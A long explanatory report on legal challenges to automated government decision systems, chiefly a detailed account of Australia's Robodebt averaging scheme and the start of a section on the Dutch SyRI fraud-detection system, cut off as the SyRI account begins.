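# What court rulings against automated government decision systems reveal about failed pre-deployment assessment

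## Automated decisions, assessment before use, and review by courts

Governments use software to decide who owes the state money, whose benefit claim looks fraudulent, what grade a pupil receives and how many hours of home care a disabled person gets. These are automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes an official decision about a person. Since the early 2010s, people affected by such systems have challenged them in courts in Europe, Australia and the United States, and judges have stopped or condemned several.

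Before a public body uses an automated system on the public, officials normally check it in some way. They may ask a lawyer whether it is legal, test it on old files or write a study of its risks. Any such check is a pre-deployment assessment. Outsiders rarely see this work, but a lawsuit can bring it into the open because the government has to defend what it did and produce documents to support its account. Rulings against these systems can therefore help show what officials checked before launch and how the harm occurred despite those checks, which is otherwise hard to find out. The cases also bear on how well courts serve as a backstop, a safeguard for when earlier ones have failed.

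Many such systems are in use. In March 2025 a minister told the British Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active. According to Counsel, the magazine of the Bar of England and Wales, these had handled 44.46 million claims. Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a register of government automation, and by September 2025 it had found nine automated tools in welfare administration. It rated six of them low in transparency.

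### What counts as an automated decision system

Artificial intelligence and automated decision-making overlap but are not the same. Counsel uses "artificial intelligence" for computer systems that work with some autonomy and generate outputs from what they learned in training. Automated decision-making is any algorithmic process that reaches decisions, with or without a human taking part. The human's part matters less than it may seem. An official who receives a list of suspect households and investigates them has made a choice, but software picked the households using a risk model, a set of indicators and weights that marks some people or addresses for investigation.

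Few of the systems in the cases that follow used modern AI. One averaged a person's income over a long period into fortnightly amounts. Others applied fixed eligibility rules, matched one database against another, or ran a formula that statisticians had fitted to past cases. Only the facial recognition in South Wales clearly depended on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. SyRI, a Dutch system for finding welfare fraud, is harder to classify because the state kept both its risk model and its algorithm secret, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*. The failures of the simpler systems cannot be blamed on the opacity of neural networks, because a clerk could have redone the calculations by hand.

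### Checks before launch

A department takes legal advice to find out whether any statute gives it the power to do what the software will do. Good advice identifies a system that has no lawful basis even if it works as its designers intended.

Accuracy testing means running the system on cases where staff already know the right answer and counting the errors. A single overall score is not enough. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a tool catches 90% of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. The tool is right about 95% of the time across all claims, yet about 85% of the claims it flags are honest. Before an agency uses such a tool, testing should show what share of the flagged claims are honest.

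European and British data protection law adds a written study, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The duty sits in Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). An organisation must carry out a DPIA before it processes personal data in a way "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people. Three situations in particular trigger the duty:

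- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out measures against those risks. The organisation must consult its data protection officer if it has one and, where appropriate, the people whose data it will use. British police forces have a parallel duty under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018. A DPIA is meant to catch intrusion that goes further than the purpose justifies. Several of the European systems discussed here were already running when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

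An equality assessment examines whether a policy affects some groups differently from others. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires British public bodies to consider, before and while they act, how a policy affects protected groups such as women and ethnic minorities. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal said the duty's purpose is to ensure that authorities think about a policy's potential discriminatory impact. Because the duty is to inquire and think, a public body can breach it even if nobody has proved that its software is biased. Thinking carefully about the matter also doesn't guarantee that the system will be unbiased.

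A pilot uses the system on a small scale, with real people and real staff. It should reveal problems that a test on old files cannot, such as letters that nobody understands or officials who accept every output without looking. A pilot comes before full use, but it already affects the people in it.

In an independent review, someone with no stake in the launch examines the system, such as a data protection authority, an auditor or an outside statistician. The reviewer should catch problems that the project's own staff have stopped noticing or would prefer to leave alone, but no one is necessarily required to act on the findings.

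These checks test different things, so passing one is no evidence about the others. For example, a system may be perfectly accurate but have no legal basis, or be lawful but fail mostly on people from one ethnic group.

### What a court examines, and what it leaves alone

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy was wise. English law provides useful terms for this, though courts in the other countries follow their own rules. Chambers' *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, lists the traditional grounds as illegality, procedural unfairness, irrationality and legitimate expectation, which protects people to whom an authority has made a clear promise. Incompatibility with human rights is a further ground.

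A public body acts illegally if it goes beyond what Parliament has allowed, misunderstands the law or uses a power for the wrong purpose. It may also act illegally by "fettering its discretion", which means following a rule so rigidly that it can't consider individual cases. A body that uses software to apply one rule to everybody is open to that complaint. British social security law has let computers make decisions since 1998, but it presumes that humans remain responsible for operating them. Counsel suggests that the law might not permit a fully automated process with little oversight.

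Fair procedure requires an agency to give the people affected a real opportunity to take part before a decision and, in many settings, reasons afterwards. An agency that cannot explain its own software will struggle to give those reasons. In the United States, the corresponding protection is due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to be heard before the state takes away a benefit or property.

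Irrationality is a much harder ground to win on. *Judicial review*, an explainer from the British think tank Institute for Government, describes it as a very high bar that claimants rarely meet. A court may find a decision irrational if it rests on evidence that could not reasonably support it. English law also imposes a duty of inquiry, which requires a public body to take reasonable steps to gather the relevant facts before it decides. This duty is the closest the general law comes to requiring public bodies to test their software.

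When a claim rests on human rights, the court has to weigh the measure itself. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal used four standard questions, which ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved it, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. Discrimination claims can also be brought under human rights law, or under equality legislation, and in those claims the claimant challenges the unequal outcome, not only the failure to consider it.

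Apart from that weighing, judges avoid deciding whether a system works well or is worth its cost. According to the Institute for Government, an English judge cannot quash a decision merely for being wrong. Chambers reports that courts generally assume disputed facts in the government's favour and are slow to criticise officials on technical matters. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025), a claimant may use expert evidence to show that a decision rested on a technical error, but only if the error is serious and incontrovertible. If another qualified expert rationally disagrees, there is no longer a justification for admitting the evidence. Courts will therefore seldom settle a disagreement between two statisticians over an error rate, and a mediocre system may survive review if it has the sound legal basis that a better one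 lacks.

In English judicial review, the evidence a judge sees depends largely on the government. The ordinary rules on disclosing documents do not apply unless the court orders otherwise. Instead, both sides have a duty of candour, which requires them to lay "all the cards face upwards on the table", and a public body must disclose relevant material even if it helps its opponent. Nearly all the evidence is written, and cross-examination is exceptional. If officials never tested a system, they have no test report to disclose, and its absence may become the most revealing evidence in the case.

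### Four ways a dispute can end

Few challenges reach a judge's final decision. The Institute for Government counted 3,597 claims for judicial review in the High Court in 2018, of which 184, about 5%, got to a full hearing. Most of the others were refused permission to proceed, withdrawn, or settled out of court. How a case ends greatly affects what we can learn from it about the checks made before a system's launch.

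A judgment given after both sides have argued their case is the best evidence, because the judge gives reasons that anyone can read, although only on the points that the parties raised. If the claimant wins, the court chooses a remedy for the breach. It may strip the decision of legal effect (a quashing order), ban an action, order the government to do something, or declare what the law is and leave the government to act on it. In England, claimants have no general right to damages. Courts elsewhere have other remedies. The Hague District Court declared that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect, according to its summary of the ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

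A consent order is a court order whose terms both sides have agreed, usually without a full trial. In England, the parties must file a short statement justifying the order, and the court approves it only if satisfied that it should. The first important order against Robodebt, Australia's scheme for raising welfare debts, was a consent order. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) describes how the Australian government conceded that it had acted unlawfully towards one of its clients, Deanna Amato. Such a concession is strong evidence on the point conceded, but much weaker evidence of how the mistake came about, because no judge has had to work through the history.

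An Australian court must approve the settlement of a class action, a lawsuit brought on behalf of many people with the same complaint. The court asks whether the terms are fair and reasonable, but does not hold a trial on who was right. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge approved a settlement in which the government paid A$112 million over Robodebt without admitting liability. In the same court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), another judge set those orders aside after a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, uncovered a good deal of evidence that had not been examined when the first settlement was approved. The new settlement provides A$475 million in compensation.

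Governments sometimes abandon a system under threat of a lawsuit, before a court has heard the case, as Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, did with its grading algorithm in August 2020. No judge then makes findings of fact, so evidence about earlier checks has to come from the public body's own papers and later inquiries. Withdrawing a system does not amount to admitting illegality, because ministers may retreat for political reasons from something a court would have upheld. If a claimant in England drops the claim instead, the challenged decision stays in force unless the public body has revoked it.

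### The cases

The table lists nine systems that somebody had the means and motive to challenge, so it cannot show how often assessments fail across government.

| Country | System | Years of use | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Robodebt, which raised welfare debts from averaged income | 2015 to 2019 | Consent order in a test case (2019); class action settlement (2021), replaced by a larger one (2026) |
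| Netherlands | SyRI, which flagged possible welfare fraud | Origins in 2003; own legislation from 2014 until 2020 | Judgment against the state (2020) |
| United Kingdom (Wales) | Live facial recognition by South Wales Police | Pilot from 2017 | Judgment on appeal, partly against the police (2020); a lower court had dismissed the claim (2019) |
| United Kingdom (England) | Exam grading algorithm | August 2020 | Withdrawal under threat of suit; no judgment |
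| United States (Michigan) | MiDAS, which made findings of unemployment fraud | 2013 to 2015 for fully automated findings | Class action settlement (2022), after the state's highest court had let the claim proceed |
| United States (Idaho) | Formula for disabled adults' care budgets | From 2011 in the contested version | Judgment against the state (2016), then a class action settlement (2017) |
| United States (Arkansas) | Formula for home care hours | 2016 to 2018 | Judgment against the state (2018) |
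| Spain | BOSCO, which checks eligibility for an electricity discount | Since 2017 | Judgment for the claimant, which had sought the source code (2025) |
| Austria | Scores for jobseekers' chances of finding work | Trial use only, before 2021 | Judgment clearing the system (2025) |

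## Australia's Robodebt scheme and its averaged incomes

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to find and recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to the June 2026 judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. That is an average of roughly A$4,070 for each person accused of owing money, and A$1,970 for each person who paid.

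Robodebt involved two federal departments. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink and pursued overpayments, came up with the scheme. The legal objections came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. Most of what we know about their dealings comes from the Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) summarises its findings for officials chapter by chapter.

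### From a year's pay to a debt

Under Australian law, the benefit a person receives for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers, however, told the tax office only how much they had paid each worker over a whole year or period of employment. Robodebt bridged the gap with income averaging, which means spreading income reported for a long period evenly over shorter ones, as if the person had earned it at a constant rate. (Michigan's unemployment agency spread wages in a similar way.)

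The process had five steps:

1. Human Services sent the tax office the names, addresses and birth dates of people who had received benefits, and the tax office returned their employers' payment summaries.
2. Software compared those summaries with the income each person had reported while on benefit.
3. If the tax office had the higher figure, Human Services wrote to the person and asked them to confirm or correct it.
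4. If the person did not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual pay in each one.
5. The software recalculated the benefit for every fortnight, and Human Services demanded back anything it had paid above that amount, sometimes with a 10% recovery fee.

The government then collected the money by cutting later benefits, seizing tax refunds or taking it from bank accounts.

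An invented example shows how averaging could produce a debt for someone who owed nothing. A casual worker remains employed by one company all year. For the first 13 fortnights she earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. For the other 13 she gets no shifts, claims benefit and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight.

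Suppose the income test ignores the first $100 a fortnight and cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450. She was on benefit for 13 fortnights, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 × 13 = $5,850. The 10% fee brings the demand to $6,435. She actually owes nothing, because she earned the money in fortnights when she claimed no benefit.

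The software divided each employer's total by the number of fortnights the person had worked for that employer, which was not always 26, according to *Handling of personal information Department of Human Services PAYG data matching program* (2019), a report by the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Pay from a six-month job was therefore spread over 13 fortnights. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, less precisely describes averaging across all the fortnights of the year. Under the method the OAIC found, averaging would cause no error for someone who left a steady job after six months and then claimed benefit, provided the employer had entered the right dates. But Human Services staff told the OAIC that they regularly came across wrong dates, which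 made little difference to annual tax and so often went uncorrected. Correct dates would not have helped the casual worker in the example, since she never left her job.

Averaging can also produce a debt that is too small. Under the same income test, a person who was on benefit all year and earned $200 every second fortnight should lose $50 of benefit in each of those 13 fortnights. Averaging gives an income of $100 a fortnight, all of which the test disregards, so the person loses nothing. The method is reliable only for people whose pay barely changes, and many people on benefits do not have such steady work.

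Officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, and the practice was not always unlawful. The Royal Commission found that they had used it fairly seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information suggesting that the result was right. Human Services had also matched its records against tax data since 2004, but a compliance officer would contact the person, ask for more information and continue to handle the case. Robodebt made averaging the default when people did not reply. According to the OAIC, the online version launched in July 2016 also extended the checks from people with the highest risk ratings to those with lower ones.

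In effect, recipients now had to disprove a debt. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a letter sent in 2016 might ask for payslips five or six years old. A contributor to Austaxpolicy who wrote about the scheme in 2017 recalled thinking at the time that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that".

### The legal advice of 2014 and what happened to it

The idea of calculating debts from averaged tax data came from the compliance branch of Human Services, where staff were under pressure to pursue more cases. In an internal minute proposing it in June 2014, the branch wrote that legislation was "not a barrier", citing a section of the Social Security Act. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding, because the section allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. The two officials behind the proposal were not lawyers, and the Commission found no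 evidence that they knew at that point that the plan was unlawful.

Social Services asked its in-house lawyers, who advised late in 2014 that a debt derived from "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. A policy adviser warned separately that the amounts might be wrong. The lawyers had worded their advice cautiously, but on 16 January 2015 a Social Services official emailed the deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, strongly advising against the proposal. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice described in the email was "unequivocal". A few days after the email, Social Services sent Human Services a list of its objections.

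Human Services did not resolve them. Two compliance officials drafted a reply, but they and their manager, Mark Withnell, later accepted that it did not sensibly answer the legal point. Withnell does not appear to have passed it on. According to the Attorney-General's Department, he instead changed the draft briefing for ministers, removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" along with any reference to changing the law.

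The briefing that ministers received in February 2015 recorded Social Services' view that the plan needed legislation, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February. He agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law.

Within two weeks, by 3 March, Human Services had prepared a formal budget proposal that no longer mentioned any legal risks, left out averaging and stated that no legislation was required. In it, the department also assured ministers that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income or calculated overpayments. On 25 March the Cabinet committee that approves spending accepted the proposal. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.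 The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion.

The Royal Commission found that the proposal was likely to mislead any minister who did not already know its history. Morrison, who knew the history, understood that the plan still involved averaging and had read only weeks earlier that it needed legislation. The Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal position had reversed. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, but the Commission found this untrue. Wilson said she had not known that Human Services would go ahead with averaging. The Commission believed her, but concluded that she had avoided looking too closely at how the scheme could work without it.

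Cabinet's procedures made the omission easier. Departments did not have to attach legal advice to a budget proposal. They answered a checklist question about whether legislation was required, but the question was ambiguous and the answer did not show who had given the legal advice or what it covered. Social Services also tended not to share its legal advice, partly because officials believed that sharing it might waive legal privilege. Social Services told Human Services its view of the plan but did not take proper steps to provide the 2014 advice. By 6 January 2017, about 18 months after the launch, Human Services had obtained no legal advice of its own, internal or external, on averaging as the scheme used it.

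Government lawyers found the fatal problem months before anyone received a Robodebt letter, but no rule forced officials to respond to the advice or show it to the ministers who were about to approve the scheme. Without such a rule, more thorough legal research would not have helped much.

### Accuracy, the pilot and privacy

Human Services also had evidence about the accuracy of averaging. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed. This figure doesn't show how large the differences were, whether the averaged debts were too high or too low, or how many people owed nothing. But it suggested that nearly all the sums the department planned to demand would be wrong, and work on the proposal still sped up.

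The pilot came too late to influence the decision to go ahead. It took place in May and June 2015, after the Cabinet committee had approved the scheme and the start date had been set for 1 July. Staff tested a manual version on 1,000 people and then on another 1,600. About 60% did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than the budget forecasts had assumed.

That result should have worried officials a great deal, because failing to respond led to averaging. Human Services later defended averaging as a "last resort", but the pilot suggested that it could become the usual method. Between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 financial years, the department did use averaging in about 52% to 66% of its debt calculations. The pilot and the 2014 comparison were separate exercises, and the people who did not respond may have differed from those whose debts staff had checked by hand. Together, though,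 the two exercises indicated that the scheme would often use a method that usually gave the wrong amount.

Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell. A November 2015 email records Withnell's advice that the briefing was not going to her. The Royal Commission could not establish whether she had heard the pilot's results orally or not at all, but thought neither possibility reflected well on her management.

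The department did not properly consult frontline staff or welfare organisations before the launch either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. She raised this within the department in early 2016, and a year later she wrote directly to Campbell. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

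It is unclear whether officials completed a privacy impact assessment before Robodebt began. Australian agencies can carry out a short "privacy threshold assessment" to decide whether a project needs a full one. The OAIC recommended that Human Services "continue" doing these threshold assessments for future changes to its data matching, which implies that it had done some, but not that it had done one before Robodebt. The Attorney-General's Department mentions no privacy impact assessment before the launch in its summary of the Commission's findings.

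However, a 2004 privacy protocol required Human Services staff to review mismatches manually and to destroy data they no longer needed. The department instead stored the matched data and used it to build up the 860,000 discrepancies that Robodebt was supposed to "clean up". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this in *Privacy insights from Australian Royal Commission's Robodebt investigation* as a common confusion between data an organisation will use and data it might use. The department did not realise that the protocol omitted the online system until journalists repeatedly asked to see the document in late 2016 and early 2017. The Royal Commission also raised a serious question about whether the tax office had been legally entitled to hand over the data.

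A privacy assessment could have uncovered these problems and might have prompted someone to ask whether annual tax records were accurate enough to calculate fortnightly benefits. It might not have addressed the legal objection to averaging, which Social Services had already identified.

### Tribunal decisions and internal warnings

By December 2016 many people were complaining publicly about the scheme. Much of the argument concerned a statistic that did not measure accuracy. Human Services disclosed that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had resulted in a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But the 80% could include averaged debts that were completely false, so the real error rate could have been much higher, and nobody could calculate it from these figures.

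Meanwhile, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider both the facts and the law in benefit decisions, was setting aside some of the debts. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, Professor Terry Carney, held that averaged tax data was not enough to prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain.

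A Human Services lawyer reviewed the decision and found no legal error and no grounds for an appeal. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. It justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member agreed with Carney. It also failed to tell other members about the decisions against it or that it had not appealed them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so the next person to receive a demand was unlikely to learn that someone else had already won on the same point.

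In 2018 Social Services discontinued an appeal to a higher level of the tribunal against another adverse decision. A departmental lawyer had noted that going ahead would bring the question of illegality into the open and undermine the scheme's "whole approach". By accepting individual defeats, the government avoided a ruling that might have stopped the whole scheme. The tribunal could correct the debts of people who appealed, but this didn't help the many others who paid without appealing.

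Several attempts within government to get advice also failed. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told officials to stop working on the request because she was concerned the advice might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to an outside investigator. It also found that she decided the department should not accept a nearly finished, critical report by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and the official responsible did not show it to the minister or the department's senior leaders.

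### How the Ombudsman was misled

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, began investigating Robodebt in January 2017, including whether the scheme complied with legislation. On 16 January his office met officials from both departments. Those from Social Services knew about the 2014 legal advice but didn't mention it.

Two days later, a Social Services official asked one of the lawyers who wrote that advice for a new opinion. The lawyer now wrote that averaging could lawfully support a debt as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong, that the lawyer had probably realised this, and that pressure from the official had influenced her.

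In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis for averaging. Staff prepared a response with both opinions attached, but the Commission found that Wilson decided to withhold the one from 2014. But Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the ministerial briefing of February 2015, which referred to new legislation, and his staff asked about it. On 1 March Social Services sent them both opinions and falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the process to deal with the earlier concerns.

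The Ombudsman published his report in April 2017. He gave substantial weight to a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, stating that the scheme complied with legislation. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked whether his department held any. Both departments later cited the Ombudsman's report in defence of Robodebt.

The Ombudsman's office had seen both legal opinions before it published, so deception does not fully explain its failure. The opinions were inconsistent, and the office did not have to accept the government's explanation for this. The Royal Commission criticised the office for failing to examine legality properly, get its own legal advice or make better use of its powers to compel answers. The office had treated the departments as cooperative despite good reason to doubt it.

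The Ombudsman's draft follow-up report contained a section on the scheme's legality. In March 2019 Renée Leon, Campbell's successor at Human Services, told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain" and pressed him to leave the section out. He did. Later that month government lawyers advised her department that a person challenging an averaged debt in court had good prospects of winning. Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman, although his final report had not yet come out.

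The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), had even less effect. In its December 2017 assessment, it correctly noted that averaging could produce wrong debts for casual workers and contractors. Human Services said it had no data on how often it used averaging to determine a debt. The OAIC rated the data quality problems a "medium risk" and recommended improvements. It published its findings on 30 September 2019, less than two months before the government abandoned averaging. The Royal Commission thought this approach too muted and noted that the regulator had chosen a type of assessment that gave it no power to demand documents.

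### The Amato case and the end of averaging

On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, who had received one of the demands, asked the Federal Court to review the decision behind it. Human Services recalculated her debt within days. The Royal Commission found that the government's strategy in the case was to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

The lawsuit did make the government seek proper legal advice. The draft advice on Masterton's prospects, delivered on 27 March 2019, recommended consulting senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the scheme as a whole. Human Services took five months to prepare and deliver its request to the Solicitor-General. On 24 September, he advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law.

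Deanna Amato had brought a challenge on 6 June. The government tried to avoid a ruling in her case too, but on 11 October its lawyers advised that it had no properly arguable defence and should make every effort to resolve the case. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not receive the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October, and Social Services did not receive it until 7 November. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The consent orders in Amato's case followed later that month.

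Those orders resolved one person's claim, but the reasoning applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone. The government eventually promised to cancel such debts and repay the money it had wrongly recovered. The court's involvement helped end averaging, but no judge heard evidence about the 2014 advice, the comparison with manual calculations or the Cabinet proposal, so the proceedings did not reveal how averaging had begun.

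The prospect of losing in court led the government to announce its retreat before the court made its orders. Tribunal members had been reaching the same legal conclusion since at least March 2017, but the department could tolerate those decisions. The Royal Commission observed that the Ombudsman had been unable to expose the maladministration in almost three years of looking into complaints, and that "it took litigation to do that".

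The scheme closed completely on 30 June 2020. The Attorney-General's Department reports that the government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22 but achieved an estimated $406 million. Running the scheme and then winding it back cost about $971 million, leaving a net loss of around $565 million.

### Why the class action was settled twice

Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action on the same day the government announced the end of averaging. They claimed that the government had unjustly enriched itself and been negligent. They later added claims for further damages, alleging that the government knew it was acting unlawfully. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about $112 million, which was shared among people from whom the government had recovered debts based on averaged incomes.

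The Royal Commission later received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission published many thousands of documents, including many that the government had not disclosed in the class action.

In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement, long after the usual deadline. They argued that the new documents supported a claim for misfeasance in public office. To succeed in such a claim, a person must show that:

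- a public officer did something invalid while purporting to carry out public duties;
- the officer knew that it was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was;
- the officer intended harm, knew that harm was likely, or was recklessly indifferent to the risk;
- the act caused damage.

Knox and Mandell argued that the judge could not have found $112 million a reasonable settlement if this evidence had been available in 2021. The court never heard the appeal because the parties agreed on a new settlement after mediation in July 2025.

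On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 orders so that he could approve the new settlement. Both sides had consented and no third party would lose out. He did not decide that the earlier judge had made a mistake. He called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration", and noted that misfeasance is difficult to prove. He thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, by which time the problems were well known, than for 2015. These comments are significant, but he made them while assessing whether a settlement was fair, relying largely on the Royal Commission's report. No court has found any official liable for misfeasance over Robodebt.

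Under the new settlement, the government pays up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. According to the Federal Court of Australia, $475 million of this is for compensation, up to $60 million is for administering the payments, and up to $13.5 million is for legal costs. A company that funded the proposed appeal receives $35 million from the compensation money. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

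People can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any further loss if they repaid a debt based wholly on averaging, or if the government recovered more than they owed under a proper recalculation. Those who never paid, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount recovered, can receive $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment, including up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness.

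The settlement also covers some people who were left out in 2021. If a Robodebt contributed materially to someone's death, a person close to them who suffered a psychiatric illness as a result can now claim. The Royal Commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths. People who received a letter but whose debt was calculated from income details they supplied still get nothing, however stressful the experience was. About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the judgment. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

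### The anti-corruption findings of 2026

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed section of its report: Morrison, Campbell, Withnell, Wilson, the Human Services chief counsel Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert, another senior official at Social Services. The anti-corruption commission published its findings in March 2026, after hearing from more than 40 witnesses.

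It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and Halbert, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

This is not a finding that the four had acted properly, or that the Royal Commission was wrong about everything they did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission applied a statutory definition of corruption to particular events, whereas the Royal Commission examined the whole scheme and could criticise poor judgement or a failure to ask questions. On some points, though, the two disagreed in substance. The Royal Commission had found, for instance, that Halbert took part in conduct designed to mislead the Ombudsman.

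The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It makes findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and important admissions made during the investigation could not be used in a prosecution. It made no recommendations because it considered that reforms following the Royal Commission should be enough to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct in future.

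## The Dutch SyRI system for finding welfare fraud

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("risk indication system"), to choose people, companies and addresses to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of employment law. Where Robodebt raised debts, SyRI produced risk reports, each naming someone whom officials considered worth investigating. The agencies that received these reports had to look into the case before imposing any penalty. Nobody outside the Dutch government could find out how SyRI chose its suspects, whereas a person with old payslips could show that a debt Robodebt had calculated by averaging was wrong.

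The technique behind SyRI predates the law that governed it. In its judgment of 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) traced it to 2003, when several public bodies agreed to fight fraud together through "intervention teams". A project called Waterproof, launched in 2005, used water consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised the project. Investigators then moved this work into a closed environment called the "black box", where they linked records and developed risk profiles until 2010. The ministry later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that SyRI was using those profiles.

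Legislation giving SyRI a specific legal basis took effect on 1 January 2014, and a decree with the detailed rules followed in September. By then agencies had used SyRI or its precursors in 22 joint projects. Officials therefore carried out their checks while drafting the law, long after agencies had begun using the method on the public.

### From agency records to risk reports

A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply the system. They had to describe the project's aim, name the risk model they wanted and list the data they would supply. The decree allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and fines. The categories also covered whether a person had health insurance and whether they had to attend a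 civic integration programme.

The agencies sent their records to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The bureau combined the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and kept a separate key linking each code to a person. Its software then compared the coded records with the risk model.

The government told the court that the model awarded points for each indicator. Rarer indicators earned more points, though rarity was not the only factor. Officials set a cut-off in advance, and cases that scored below it went no further. For example, an invented model with a cut-off of 10 might give six points to a person on social assistance who registers several vehicles in a short time, and five to a person whose housing benefit is for an address where they don't seem to live. Someone with only one of these indicators would stay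 below the cut-off, but someone with both would score 11 and become a potential hit.

Awarding points for rarity makes sense only if the rare circumstance is more common among people who commit fraud than among those who don't. Having triplets, for example, is rare but doesn't suggest fraud. The government said that inspectors had validated the model and that the indicators had worked in practice, but it gave the court no way to check this.

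The bureau decoded only the potential hits and passed them to the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate, then destroyed its remaining project files within four weeks. Analysts at the inspectorate examined the hits, discarded some and turned the rest into risk reports for the agencies in the project. The police and public prosecutors could also ask for the reports. The agencies had to tell the ministry what the reports had led to within 20 months of the project's start, so that the inspectorate could improve the model.

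### What stayed secret

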